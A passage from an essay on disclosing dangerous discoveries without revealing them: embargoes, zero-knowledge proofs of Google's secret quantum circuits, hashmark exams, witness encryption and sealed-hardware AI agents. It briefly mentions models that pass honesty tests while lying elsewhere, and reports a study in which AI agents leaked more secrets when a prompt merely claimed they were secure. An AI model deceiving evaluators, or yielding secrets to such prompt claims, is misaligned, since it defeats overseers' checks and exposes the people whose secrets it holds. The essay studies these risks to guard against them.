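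The post can't have started the attacks, since the earliest attempts came three days before it. Arghire reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. This is a familiar problem with patching, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed.

Even so, the feared disaster did not happen. In late October the security commentator Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no real breaches. As far as he could tell, none of the publicly available attack programs worked. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, reportedly had working ones but had not released them. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that a wave of mass hacking had been largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of known breaches doesn't settle that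 question, because the alarm may be what got people to patch.

The episode is fairly good evidence for embargoes, even ones that leak. The leak revealed that the flaws existed but not a working method, which was hard to reconstruct. Timing also helped, because if the same post had appeared in mid-September, the developers would have had no finished patch to release early.

Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October release and was still awaiting a fix in mid-November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. The next release fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October release had only partly fixed, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

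### Giving vetted defenders stronger models

AI companies have begun to apply conditional disclosure to the tools that find flaws as well as to the flaws. A model that can find a hole in a bank's website could help both attackers and defenders, so companies train their public models to refuse some security requests and relax the limits for people they have verified.

Security professionals, including maintainers of open-source software, can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Those accepted get a version of Claude with safeguards adjusted to allow legitimate defensive work. Glasswing was more exclusive and offered a stronger model. Its partners had to keep their findings inside the program until May, when Anthropic changed the rules to let them tell regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating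 Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged the two programs into three levels of access in October.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals had to verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. In April it offered users who passed further checks a model that refused fewer security requests.

The PHP case suggests that such arrangements can work. Calif's audit, part of an OpenAI program for open-source projects, took less than two weeks to show that a bug the maintainers had set aside was an emergency.

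But these checks establish who someone is and what job they do, not what they intend. Their requests may not reveal it either, because a penetration tester (someone a company pays to break into its systems) asks for much the same things as a criminal hacker. A verified user can also turn dishonest or have a password stolen. Some honest people will fail the checks or never apply. A student with no employer to vouch for her may struggle to prove a professional purpose, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym may not want to give a company his passport. Small organizations that only run the software, such as the clinic with the booking website, have nobody to apply for them. They depend on someone else to find the flaw and on the maker to fix it.

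### What does not carry over

The company that owns the clinic's software can fix it and send every customer the new version, but a mathematician who discovers a fast way to factor large numbers has no such company to notify. Standards bodies can recommend a different kind of encryption, but every bank, phone maker and government would have to adopt it separately, and thieves could still read the records they had already copied.

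Deadlines would not work the same way either. A threat to publish in 90 days can push a slow company to act. The same threat made to everyone who uses encryption would mostly hurt bank customers, who can't replace the encryption themselves. The closest precedent is probably Anthropic's exception for internet standards, under which it sets no fixed deadline and works out a timetable with the vendor.

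Fixing a flaw before someone exploits it is even harder in biology. A researcher who learns how to make a virus more dangerous can warn vaccine makers, but no company can fix people's vulnerability to it by sending out a patch, as it could for software.

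## How can someone prove they hold a dangerous result without revealing it?

A software company can check a reported flaw by following the researcher's steps, but the mathematician with the fast factoring method can't give every bank her steps. She needs to show that her method works while keeping it secret.

### Fixing a text in advance with a hash

The simplest tool is a commitment, a published code that lets people check later that a secret text hasn't changed. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws are commitments. The mathematician could print a hash of her method in a newspaper, which would also prove the date.

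Scientists did something similar long before computers. Commenters on Aaronson's post recalled that Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it only two years later, and that Galileo sent anagrams to Kepler. Anagrams make poor commitments because the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Kepler, for example, rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a line about two moons of Mars. Nobody knows how to find two texts that give the same code under SHA-256, a standard hash function.

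Readers can sometimes work out a short secret from its hash by guessing. If they know the mathematician has broken one of twenty ciphers, they can hash all twenty names and see which one matches. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before she hashes it, and keeping the string secret until the end.

A hash can't show that her method works, just as Anthropic's hashes can't show that the flaws it claims to have found are real. A hash also doesn't show who wrote the text, and a cheat could publish hashes of a hundred different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Commitments are useful for settling later disputes about who had what and when, but they don't give a bank a reason to act now.

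### Proving an ability, and proving that a program ran

The bank could test her instead. It picks two secret primes of 300 digits each, multiplies them and sends her the product. If she sends back the primes, the bank has excellent evidence that she can factor, since nobody else can factor numbers that large. The bank learns nothing about her method, and it already knew the primes. This is a simple zero-knowledge proof. Aaronson noted that mathematicians in the 1500s did something similar when they challenged rivals to contests over equations that only the challengers could solve.

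However, a dishonest bank might send her the number that protects a competitor's website, and her answer would break that protection. So before she replies, the bank should prove that it already knows the factors, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof of its own.

This test requires her to run the method, which she can't do if the result is a design for a machine that nobody has built. In that case, she can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs an ordinary program on a secret input and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a small example in which a public program adds two numbers. Somebody runs it on the secret numbers 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with the proof. A reader can confirm that the program produced 5 but can't tell whether the inputs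 were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

The zkVM breaks the program into simple processor instructions. The machine's state before each instruction determines its state after, so the software can write each step as an equation. The proof shows that all the equations hold without revealing the values in them. SP1, the zkVM that Google used, cuts a long run into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece, and merges the results into one short proof that a reader can check quickly. Making the proof takes a lot of computation because the software has to account for every step.

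### Google's hidden circuits

Google Quantum AI used this method on March 30, 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) announced a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than earlier methods. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic. A private key is a huge number, and the matching public key is the point on a curve reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Computing the public key from the private key is easy. Nobody knows a practical way to do the reverse on an ordinary computer, but an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994 would do it on a large quantum computer.

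Researchers measure the resources a quantum attack needs in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. According to Babbush and colleagues, the whole attack needs no more than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do it, close to a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates. If the machine did half the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might redirect the money before the payment went through.

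Google's team had published its earlier estimates for RSA, another widely used kind of encryption, in full, but this time it withheld the circuits, the step-by-step designs for the computation. Babbush and colleagues argued that the circuits had become too risky to publish, but that the estimates of the resources an attack needs still had to be published, because people who overestimate them will put off replacing their cryptography. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself do damage, since a cryptocurrency is worth only what people believe it is worth. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said the team had talked to the US government beforehand and urged other researchers to follow the same practice.

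The proof covers one step of the attack, the addition of two points on the curve. This step accounts for most of the cost, and an ordinary computer can simulate Google's circuits for it. The team wrote a public program that took a secret circuit as its input and did four things inside the zkVM:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash and published it.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random-looking pairs of points.
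3. It simulated the circuit on all 9,024 pairs and checked every answer.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they stayed within the stated limits.

One commenter on Aaronson's post complained that nobody could know whether the published hash belonged to the circuit Google described. Craig Gidney, who designed the circuits, replied that the proof shows that it does, because the program hashes the same circuit it tests.

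For a single addition, one circuit was limited to 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates, and the other to 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Each used at most 17 million operations in total. A full attack needs 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates to look up values in a table. That gives about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, both below the figures Google announced.

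### What 9,024 tests guarantee

Suppose a circuit gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs. If the tests are random and independent, its chance of passing every one is

P(pass) = (1 − ε)^9024

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all the tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | less than 1 in 10^39 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | about 41% |

A prover can't get a circuit that is wrong 1% of the time past this test. A circuit that is wrong 0.1% of the time would usually fail, but the prover could try again. The test inputs come from the circuit's bytes, so adding two steps that cancel each other out changes the inputs without changing what the circuit does. After roughly 8,000 tries, one version should pass.

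*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have done this in an open contest to design circuits that perform the same step with fewer resources. The contest used a test modeled on Google's. About half of the audited design changes came with a search for test inputs that the circuit would happen to pass, and in 19 of 400 accepted entries that search was the main change. A close variant of the circuit leading in late July got about 0.19% of random inputs wrong. A circuit with that error rate would pass the test by luck only about once in 30 million tries.

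Nothing suggests that Google searched for test inputs that its circuits would happen to pass, and it claimed only that the circuits are right at least 99% of the time. A discloser who wanted to make a stronger claim could publish the circuit's hash first, then take the test inputs from a public lottery held the next day.

An accuracy of 99% is probably good enough for an attacker. If the errors in the 28 additions add up, as many as 28% of attempts would fail, and the attacker would need about 1.4 attempts on average. But the proof doesn't establish this. Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* says Google never explained how errors in one addition affect the full attack. It adds that the proof leaves out the rest of Shor's algorithm, and that the figure of 500,000 physical qubits depends on hardware performing at a scale nobody has demonstrated.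 Outsiders could confirm the claim Google had chosen to make, but they couldn't study the circuits for mistakes or improvements.

Simon (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, asked a cryptography mailing list whether anybody had reviewed the attack independently. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, replied that for this type of claim the proof was arguably a stronger check than peer review. That seems right for the gate counts, since few reviewers would simulate a circuit 9,024 times, but it assumes that the checking program works.

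### The forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof for a fake circuit, and Google's verification software accepted it. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which would have made it better than Google's on all three measures.

Keegan Ryan, who made the forgery, knew little about quantum circuits when he started. He looked for mistakes in the checking program instead. One mistake let a specially prepared circuit use Toffoli gates that the program did not count. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that no real quantum computer could, which made the design much easier. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Ryan suspected that Google had left out some safety checks to save money, because each check makes a zkVM proof more expensive to produce.

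Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues issued a revised paper on April 15. The hashes of both circuits had changed, which could have looked suspicious. The team explained that the circuits were the same, that it now hashed the circuit files directly, and that anyone could still check the old hashes with the old code.

The forgery showed how much a reader has to take on trust, though it didn't show that Google's estimates were wrong. A zkVM proof establishes that a certain program accepted a secret input. To conclude that a good circuit exists, the reader must also believe that the program has no serious bugs, that the compiler translated it faithfully, and that the proof system is sound. Trail of Bits describes this as shifting trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers. Babbush and colleagues also acknowledge that the last stage of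 Google's proof relies on elliptic curves, so the quantum computer they warn about could forge it.

It is better to rely on these than on a company's word, because outsiders can inspect them. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the program with clear instructions. A bank that receives such a proof should ask how long the checking program has been public and who has tried to break it. Two weeks of public scrutiny was enough to find a way to forge a proof, and a swindler could use a forged proof to frighten cryptocurrency holders into selling.

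### How the secret came out

The circuits themselves stayed secret for 63 days. On June 1, Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher at the French institute Inria, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which gives two designs with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He also released his code so that anyone could reproduce the result, as earlier papers in the field had allowed. He left the argument over disclosure for another occasion.

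Others soon went further. The company Eigen Labs launched *ECDSA.Fail* in late May, and it drew more than a hundred participants, most of them working with AI agents. Justin Drake, one of its organizers, also co-authored Google's paper. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the full attack to 835 qubits, though with about 24 times as many gates as Google's smaller version.

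| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| *ECDSA.Fail*, late July | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The contest figure is for a version adapted to fit into the full attack, and Long and colleagues caution that the teams counted resources in slightly different ways. Even so, within four months an open contest had produced a design that appears to beat the secret one on both measures.

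In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated Schrottenloher the day his preprint came out. Gidney also explained why he hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Different quantum circuits share the same basic parts, and a few months before the announcement his team had published a way to make one of those parts more efficient, in a paper about an unrelated algorithm. Anyone could work out the main idea by reading that paper together with the one announcing the result, as Schrottenloher did.

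### Gidney's objections

Gidney had discovered the improvement a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual. Some people objected that companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he readily agreed because he thought such proofs were fun. Afterward, he gave three reasons not to do it again.

Announcing that a secret solution exists makes people want to find it. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. If the rate of rediscovery rose in proportion, a secret that would have lasted fifty years on average would last six months.

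Knowing that an answer exists can help people find it. As a student, George Dantzig solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A researcher who knows that a more efficient circuit exists won't give up after a bad month for fear that she is looking for something impossible.

Proving that you hold a dangerous result exposes you to coercion, because criminals and spies then know whom to threaten. Gidney wrote that if quantum computers able to break encryption already existed, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew how to drastically reduce the resources the attack needs.

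He concluded that the benefits were negligible and that researchers should "just publish openly." Ivezic (2026) came to agree. Two months after defending the proof on the mailing list, he wrote in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Schrottenloher's open circuits were what security teams had needed in March, because the teams could now reproduce the numbers themselves.

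Any announcement that leaves out the method still draws attention to the result and reveals that an answer exists, whether or not it includes a proof. A commenter on Aaronson's post mentioned an attack on ordinary cryptography that researchers announced in 2017 without the details. Somebody else worked it out within a week. A proof probably makes both problems worse, because rivals may suspect that a bare claim is a bluff, and a convincing proof removes that doubt for attackers as well as for banks.

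The best reply on Google's behalf is that the secret didn't need to last. Defenders needed a believable number, and they got one on the first day. Symbolic Software complained about the evidence, but it still told its clients to design every new system with post-quantum cryptography, without having seen a circuit. Sixty-three days is also a poor measure of how long such secrets last in general, since Google's team had already published the key idea. A discovery whose key idea hasn't been published might stay secret for longer. If researchers will one day have to withhold attacks that thieves can actually run, it makes sense to try out the tools while a bug in the checking program costs nobody any money.

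For this result, Gidney's argument still seems stronger. Open publication would have given Symbolic Software the same number with stronger evidence, and thieves had no machine to run the circuits on. Google's reply is much stronger for an attack that runs on ordinary computers, but the danger of coercion is also greatest in that case. A company with guards and lawyers that has already briefed its government can tolerate that risk more easily than a mathematician working alone.

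### Which results a program can check

A discloser can use a zkVM only if a program can check whether the result is real. Programs can check circuits and many software flaws. A researcher could run the faulty software inside a zkVM with her secret attack as input and prove that the attack makes the software do something it should never do, such as hand over another user's password. Babbush and colleagues note that others had already suggested this use but had mostly demonstrated it on flaws that were already public. Such proofs could answer part of Schneier's complaint about Anthropic's unpublished flaws, though proving a run of a large piece of software might take too much computation.

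Mathematicians can also write proofs in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Running this checker inside a zkVM would show that a theorem has a valid proof without revealing the proof. The mathematician could publish the hash of her factoring program as a commitment, then prove in zero knowledge that the program with that hash factors any number of a given length within a stated number of steps. The theorem would have to be public, so rivals would learn what to aim for, and someone would need to check that it means what she says it means.

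Results that a program can check are unusually easy to rediscover, because the same program can grade guesses. Contestants in *ECDSA.Fail* had AI agents propose a change, run the test, keep the change if it scored better, and repeat. They submitted more than 800 circuits in about eight weeks. A discloser who publishes a good checking program therefore also helps rivals search for the result she is withholding.

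Most claims about AI alignment don't qualify. A researcher who says that her training method makes models honest has no program that can check whether a model is honest. She could prove that a secretly trained model scored 95% on a public test of honesty, but the proof would be valid even if the model had learned to pass the test and lie elsewhere.

Biology has the same difficulty, because the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. The researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence could have proved that it had a certain length, or that it differed from every known toxin by a certain amount. Neither proof would have shown whether existing antitoxins worked against the toxin, and the researchers seem to have got that wrong.

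## How can two parties check each other's understanding before either reveals anything?

A zero-knowledge proof can persuade a bank that a mathematician has a dangerous result, but she learns nothing about the bank from it. Before she tells its engineers anything, she may want to know whether they have already found the result and, if not, whether they could understand it.

### When both sides may already know the secret

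Suppose banks build their encryption from about 1,000 standard components, and Ines has found a serious weakness in one of them. Tomas, who designs encryption for a bank, hints that he has found one too. If they have found the same weakness, they could work together on a repair. But if Ines names her component and Tomas was bluffing or had a different one in mind, she has given her secret away.

Fagin, Naor and Winkler's *Comparing Information Without Leaking It* (1996) addresses the same problem. In its best-known version, two managers have each heard a confidential complaint and want to know whether it came from the same employee, without naming anyone. Fagin and colleagues wanted both managers to learn only whether the names match, and outsiders to learn nothing. They also wanted the method to be simple, work at a distance, and not reward cheating. Cryptographers already had methods that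 did well on everything except simplicity.

When there are few candidates, the managers can use paper cups to check whether the same person complained to both of them. The Weizmann Institute's *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, a web page about the puzzle, credits this method to Miki Ajtai of IBM. The managers line up twenty identical cups and put a name in front of each. Each manager drops a folded slip reading "Yes" into the cup of the person who complained to them and a slip reading "No" into each of the other nineteen. They then remove the names, shuffle the cups and look for one that holds two "Yes" slips.

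Ines and Tomas could compare names by swapping hashes instead, since equal names give equal hashes, but Tomas could then hash all 1,000 component names in less than a second and see which one matches hers. A long random string protects an ordinary commitment from this kind of guessing, but it doesn't help here because Tomas needs the string to compare his answer with hers. Once he has it, he can hash the whole list again.

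The remedy is to make each guess require the other person's cooperation. The Weizmann Institute's *The Envelope Please* describes how to do this with envelopes. Ines and Tomas first agree on a code of 0s and 1s for every component. For each digit of the code, each of them picks two random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and seals them in separate envelopes. Ten digits are enough for 1,000 components, but two are enough to show the idea:

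| | First digit is 0 | First digit is 1 | Second digit is 0 | Second digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's numbers | 17 | 52 | 8 | 31 |
| Tomas's numbers | 40 | 9 | 23 | 66 |

They exchange envelopes, and each opens only the ones that spell out their own component. If both have component 01, Ines opens Tomas's 40 and 66 and adds her own 17 and 31, which makes 154. Tomas opens her 17 and 31, adds his own 40 and 66, and also gets 154. If Tomas instead has component 11, he gets 52 + 31 + 9 + 66 = 158, and they know their components differ. Ines can't work backward from 158 to his component, because the total includes a number of his that she never saw. Both should write down their totals before showing them, or a bluffer could repeat the other's total.

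Computers can do the same job with a password-authenticated key exchange. Two people each type in a short password, and their machines trade a few messages. If the passwords match, both machines end up with the same long encryption key. If they don't, the keys are unrelated. Magic Wormhole, a free file-transfer tool, uses this method. It gives the sender a short code to read out to the receiver. An attacker who tries to intercept the file has one chance in 65,536 of guessing the code, and a wrong guess ends the attempt.

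Ines and Tomas can use the name of the weak component as the password. A bluffer who picks at random then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. Ten tries would raise his chance to 1%, so Ines should allow only one run and make sure that he doesn't come back under another name. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a failed run rules out one candidate, and a lucky guess both tells him her secret and convinces her that he already knew it.

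A match proves less when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose one in ten people who make Tomas's claim are telling the truth. If bluffers guess at random, a match makes it 99% likely that he knows the answer. But if people have long suspected the component and one bluffer in five would name it, a match makes it only 36% likely. Ines can make guessing harder by adding a second fact to the password, such as a number that only somebody with a working attack could calculate.

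Ines also has to worry about recordings. In *Hybrid Post-Quantum Password Authenticated Key Exchange*, Vos, Jarecki and Wood (2026) warn that anyone who breaks the mathematics behind such an exchange can test every possible password against an old recording of it. They see little danger for one-time passwords, which are worthless after use, but Ines's password is the secret itself and would still be worth stealing years later. Their draft standard runs an ordinary exchange followed by a post-quantum one, and an attacker would have to break both. The combination is new and few people have reviewed it, but Ines has more reason than most to want it because she is comparing notes on broken encryption.

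In practice, an equality test is most likely to fail because the two sides type the same secret differently. "Component 12-B" and "component 12B", for example, give unrelated keys. A numbered public list solves this for components. It doesn't help two people who have each found a way to factor large numbers, because they will describe it differently and may have found different methods. They would do better to test each other by exchanging numbers to factor. Equality tests suit secrets with short, standard names, which are also the easiest to guess.

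### Testing a recipient who doesn't know the secret

Most of the people who need a dangerous result don't have it yet. Tomas may not know which component is weak, but he can still show that he could repair it. Ines could give him a published proof with a mistake planted in it and ask him to find it, or ask how he would replace a component in a bank that can't shut down for a day.

If her questions all concern one obscure branch of mathematics, Tomas learns where to look for her discovery. She can mix in questions about other branches, but this makes the exam longer and the score harder to interpret.

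Hashmarks are exams with a similar design, meant to measure what AI models know about subjects such as biological weapons without publishing an answer key. Each expert writes questions and hashes every answer together with its question. The other experts answer the same questions independently and hash their answers too. An auditor, who sees only the hashes, throws out any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree. The remaining questions go online with their hashes. Anyone can then answer a question, hash the answer in the same way and check whether it matches the published hash.

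The answers have to be exact and hard to guess. A deliberately slow hash function slows down guessing. At one minute per guess, trying a list of 1,000 common chemicals would take about 17 hours on one processor core, which would deter a casual visitor but not a laboratory. An AI model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers first. Decoy questions draw attention away from the sensitive ones, but if only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a candidate who scores 90% may have missed every sensitive one.

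Ines already knows the answers to her own exam, so hashing them gives her little. Hashing would be more useful to a journal or government office that ran the exam for her, because its staff could mark the answers without keeping a file of dangerous facts. The original design publishes the hashes, but the staff should keep them secret so that applicants can't check guesses at home until they pass. The staff should also mark the exams themselves instead of letting applicants do it. With those changes, an office could run such an exam now using ordinary software.

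### Locking the result so that only the right people can open it

An exam needs someone to run it, so Ines may prefer to encrypt her result, post it online and let anyone with the right knowledge open it. The simplest way is to use the answer to a question as the key, but then anyone can download the file and try all 1,000 possible answers.

A better cipher doesn't fully solve this problem. Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025), in *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, worked out exactly when Alice can send a public message that tells Bob a secret *X* if he knows some other fact *Y*, and tells him nothing at all about *X* if he doesn't. It is possible if and only if, for every possible answer *y*,

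Σ P(*y* | *x*) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible values *x* of the secret. Suppose *Y* is equally likely to be any of 1,000 answers, whatever the secret is. If the secret has 4 possible values, the sum is 4/1,000 and Alice can do it. If it has 2,000, the sum is 2 and she can't. An answer that is easy to guess is also useless. If there are two possible secrets and the answer is "yes" 90% of the time in either case, the sum for "yes" is 1.8. A page of mathematics has vastly more than 1,000 possible values, so no short answer can hide it perfectly. Ines has to settle for a lock that is merely too hard to break with the computers people have.

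**Witness encryption** is the most ambitious method of this kind. In *Witness Encryption and its Applications* (2013), Garg, Gentry and colleagues asked whether someone could encrypt a message so that only a person who knows the solution to a certain puzzle, called the "witness", can read it. The puzzle could be a newspaper crossword or finding a short proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a problem about prime numbers. Any puzzle would do if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The sender doesn't need to know the solution, or even whether there is one.

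Their construction turns every such puzzle into one of choosing pieces that together cover a set of numbers exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 1 to 4 and the pieces are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. The sender picks a secret random value for each number, *a*₁ to *a*₄, and uses the product *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄ to hide the message. For each piece she publishes a disguised product of its values, such as *a*₁*a*₂ for {1, 2}. The disguise lets people multiply these products but not divide them. Someone who knows that {1, 2} and {3, 4} solve the puzzle can multiply the products for those two pieces to recover the one that hides the message.

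Division must be banned because it would let an attacker open the lock without an exact cover. For example, the pieces {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {3} contain no exact cover, but an attacker who could divide would multiply the first two and divide by the third to remove the extra *a*₃.

Ines could lock her attack to any puzzle whose solution a computer can check, such as finding a formal proof of a theorem. However, Garg and colleagues guarantee secrecy only when the puzzle has no solution, and they left stronger definitions to later work. Ines knows her puzzle has a solution, so she would need one of those stronger definitions to guarantee that the attack stays secret from anyone who hasn't found it.

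General witness encryption is also far from usable. *Implementable Witness Encryption from Arithmetic Affine Determinant Programs* (Soukhanov, Rebenko and colleagues, February 2026) presented what its designers believed was the most efficient general scheme yet, and estimated that one locked message would take up hundreds of terabytes. Six months later, three of the designers helped to break it. *Breaking ADP-Based Witness Encryption* (El Gebali, Rebenko and colleagues, 2026) showed how to recover the message from the public file without solving any puzzle, and the attack also worked on the 2020 scheme that theirs had improved on. *Cryptanalysis of a Candidate Witness Encryption Scheme for Affine Determinant Programs* (Jo, 2026) described a separate attack on the older scheme. Versions for a few special kinds of puzzle are practical. Babylon Labs, a Bitcoin company, uses one in a system for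 checking proofs and reports a thousandfold saving in storage and setup costs.

Even a perfect witness encryption scheme would suit few disclosers. If Ines locks her method with a puzzle that only someone who has the method can solve, whoever opens the file learns nothing new. She could usefully lock a repair this way, or a private address where other discoverers can reach her. If she picks an easier puzzle, any thief who solves it can also open the file, and she can't take it back. Garg and colleagues point out that witness encryption is most useful when the sender may be unavailable or dead. While both people can go online, older methods that let their computers work out a joint answer from private inputs are enough.

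**Conditional disclosure of secrets** is narrower than what Ines wants, despite its name. *Protecting Data Privacy in Private Information Retrieval Schemes* (Gertner, Ishai and colleagues, 1999) introduced it as a building block for databases that let a user look up one entry without revealing which one or seeing any others. Alice and Bob both know a secret, and each holds a private number. Each sends Carol one message, and she can recover the secret only if the two numbers meet a publicly known condition. The condition applies to Alice's and Bob's numbers, so it doesn't test Carol's understanding.

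The method could still help with paperwork, such as checking that two offices' records match. Suppose a university and a licensing board each have a registration number for Tomas, and Ines wants him to receive the key to her file only if the numbers match. She gives both offices the key, 42, and two random numbers, 20 and 35. All the arithmetic wraps around at 101, as a clock's does at 12. If the university's number is 7, it sends Tomas 42 + 20 × 7 + 35 = 217, which wraps around to 15. If the board's number is also 7, it sends 20 × 7 + 35 = 175, which wraps around to 74. Tomas subtracts 74 from 15 and gets −59, which wraps around to 42. If the board's number is 8, it sends 94 and he gets 22, which is useless to him because every key is still equally possible. The offices don't have to show each other their records, but Ines has to trust both of them with the key.

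For a simple condition like this one, the method needs only school arithmetic. The open questions are mostly about the resources such methods require. *Graph-Theoretic Characterization of Noise Capacity of Conditional Disclosure of Secrets* (2025) studies how much shared randomness Alice and Bob need, and theorists are still working on the minimum requirements, as in *New lower bounds for CDS and f-routing* (2026).

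### Letting a machine look and then forget

If Tomas inspects Ines's attack himself, he can't make himself forget it. A computer program can inspect the attack, report a verdict and then have its memory wiped.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea by having an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price. If they agree, the machine releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes the whole session. This addresses Arrow's paradox because the investor's agent can examine the invention before the investor pays, but can't keep it if there is no deal.

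Stephenson and colleagues prefer full inspection to zero-knowledge proofs because a buyer may not know what to ask. For example, a seller might prove that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline. The buyer assumes it is a forklift, pays for it, and receives an elephant. An agent that could inspect the elephant before the sale would have known to ask how much it eats.

The scheme relies on sealed hardware staying sealed, and people do break into it from time to time. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. Suppose each conspirator has a chance *p* of leaving traces that expose the plot, and each pays a penalty *C* if it comes out. They all get away with it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each then gains a *k*th of the secret's value. The conspiracy doesn't pay as long as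 the secret is worth no more than

Φ = *k* *C* (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With five conspirators, each facing a 30% chance of exposure, and a penalty of $10 million, Φ is about $250 million. For an invention worth more than that, the recommendation is to disclose only part of it.

That limit makes sense for inventions but is much too generous for dangerous discoveries. It accounts for the penalty and the conspirators' gain, but not for everyone else's losses. An attack on bank encryption might sell to a criminal gang for $20 million but cost bank customers billions. A foreign intelligence service may not care about the penalty at all.

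The agents also have to be competent. Stephenson and colleagues show that the bargain still works when agents make fairly large mistakes over price, provided the investor sets a maximum budget. In one of their examples, the investor still benefits with a cap when errors are 50% larger than he could tolerate without one. But nobody can set a similar cap on the harm from releasing an attack to the wrong person.

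Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether AI agents can tell when it is safe to talk. They asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent answering an investor's question. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much each reply gave away, from 0 to 1. None of the models was really inside sealed hardware, and Bottazzi and Park made up the results of the security check. Averaged over 2,000 runs, the scores were:

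| What the agent knew | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in sealed hardware | 0.30 |
| The prompt claimed that it was | 0.45 |
| The prompt claimed it, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| The prompt claimed it, but the check failed | 0.09 |

Every model disclosed less when the check failed, but a passed check had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash cut theirs by about 70%. Newer models have since replaced most of these and may do better. But the jump from 0.30 to 0.45 is worrying for anyone with a dangerous secret, since an attacker can easily add a sentence to a prompt. Ines shouldn't leave this judgment to an agent. Ordinary software can check the hardware's signed report of what it is running and load the attack only if nothing is wrong.

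For her purposes, the machine can also be much simpler than a bargaining agent. Tomas submits his bank's design, and a program compares it with her attack and outputs only "affected" or "unaffected". With two possible outputs, the program can reveal very little at a time, whereas an agent that can write free text might reveal the secret in its explanation.

### A protocol for two researchers

Ines and Tomas can combine these tools, as in the following example. Ines has an attack on one of the 1,000 components, and it runs on ordinary computers. She and Tomas write down the stopping rules before they begin, because it is hard to refuse a pleasant colleague who has already passed four tests.

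1. **Terms and commitment.** They agree in writing how long Tomas will keep the matter confidential and what he may do with what he learns. Ines writes out her attack, adds a random string, and gives Tomas and a notary the hash. She stops if he won't sign or if his employer doesn't confirm who he is.
2. **Proof that she has something.** Tomas encrypts a different random message with each of the 1,000 components and sends her the results, along with a hash of each message. She breaks the one she can and proves in zero knowledge that she has recovered a message matching one of the hashes, without showing which. He leaves if she can't do it within a week.
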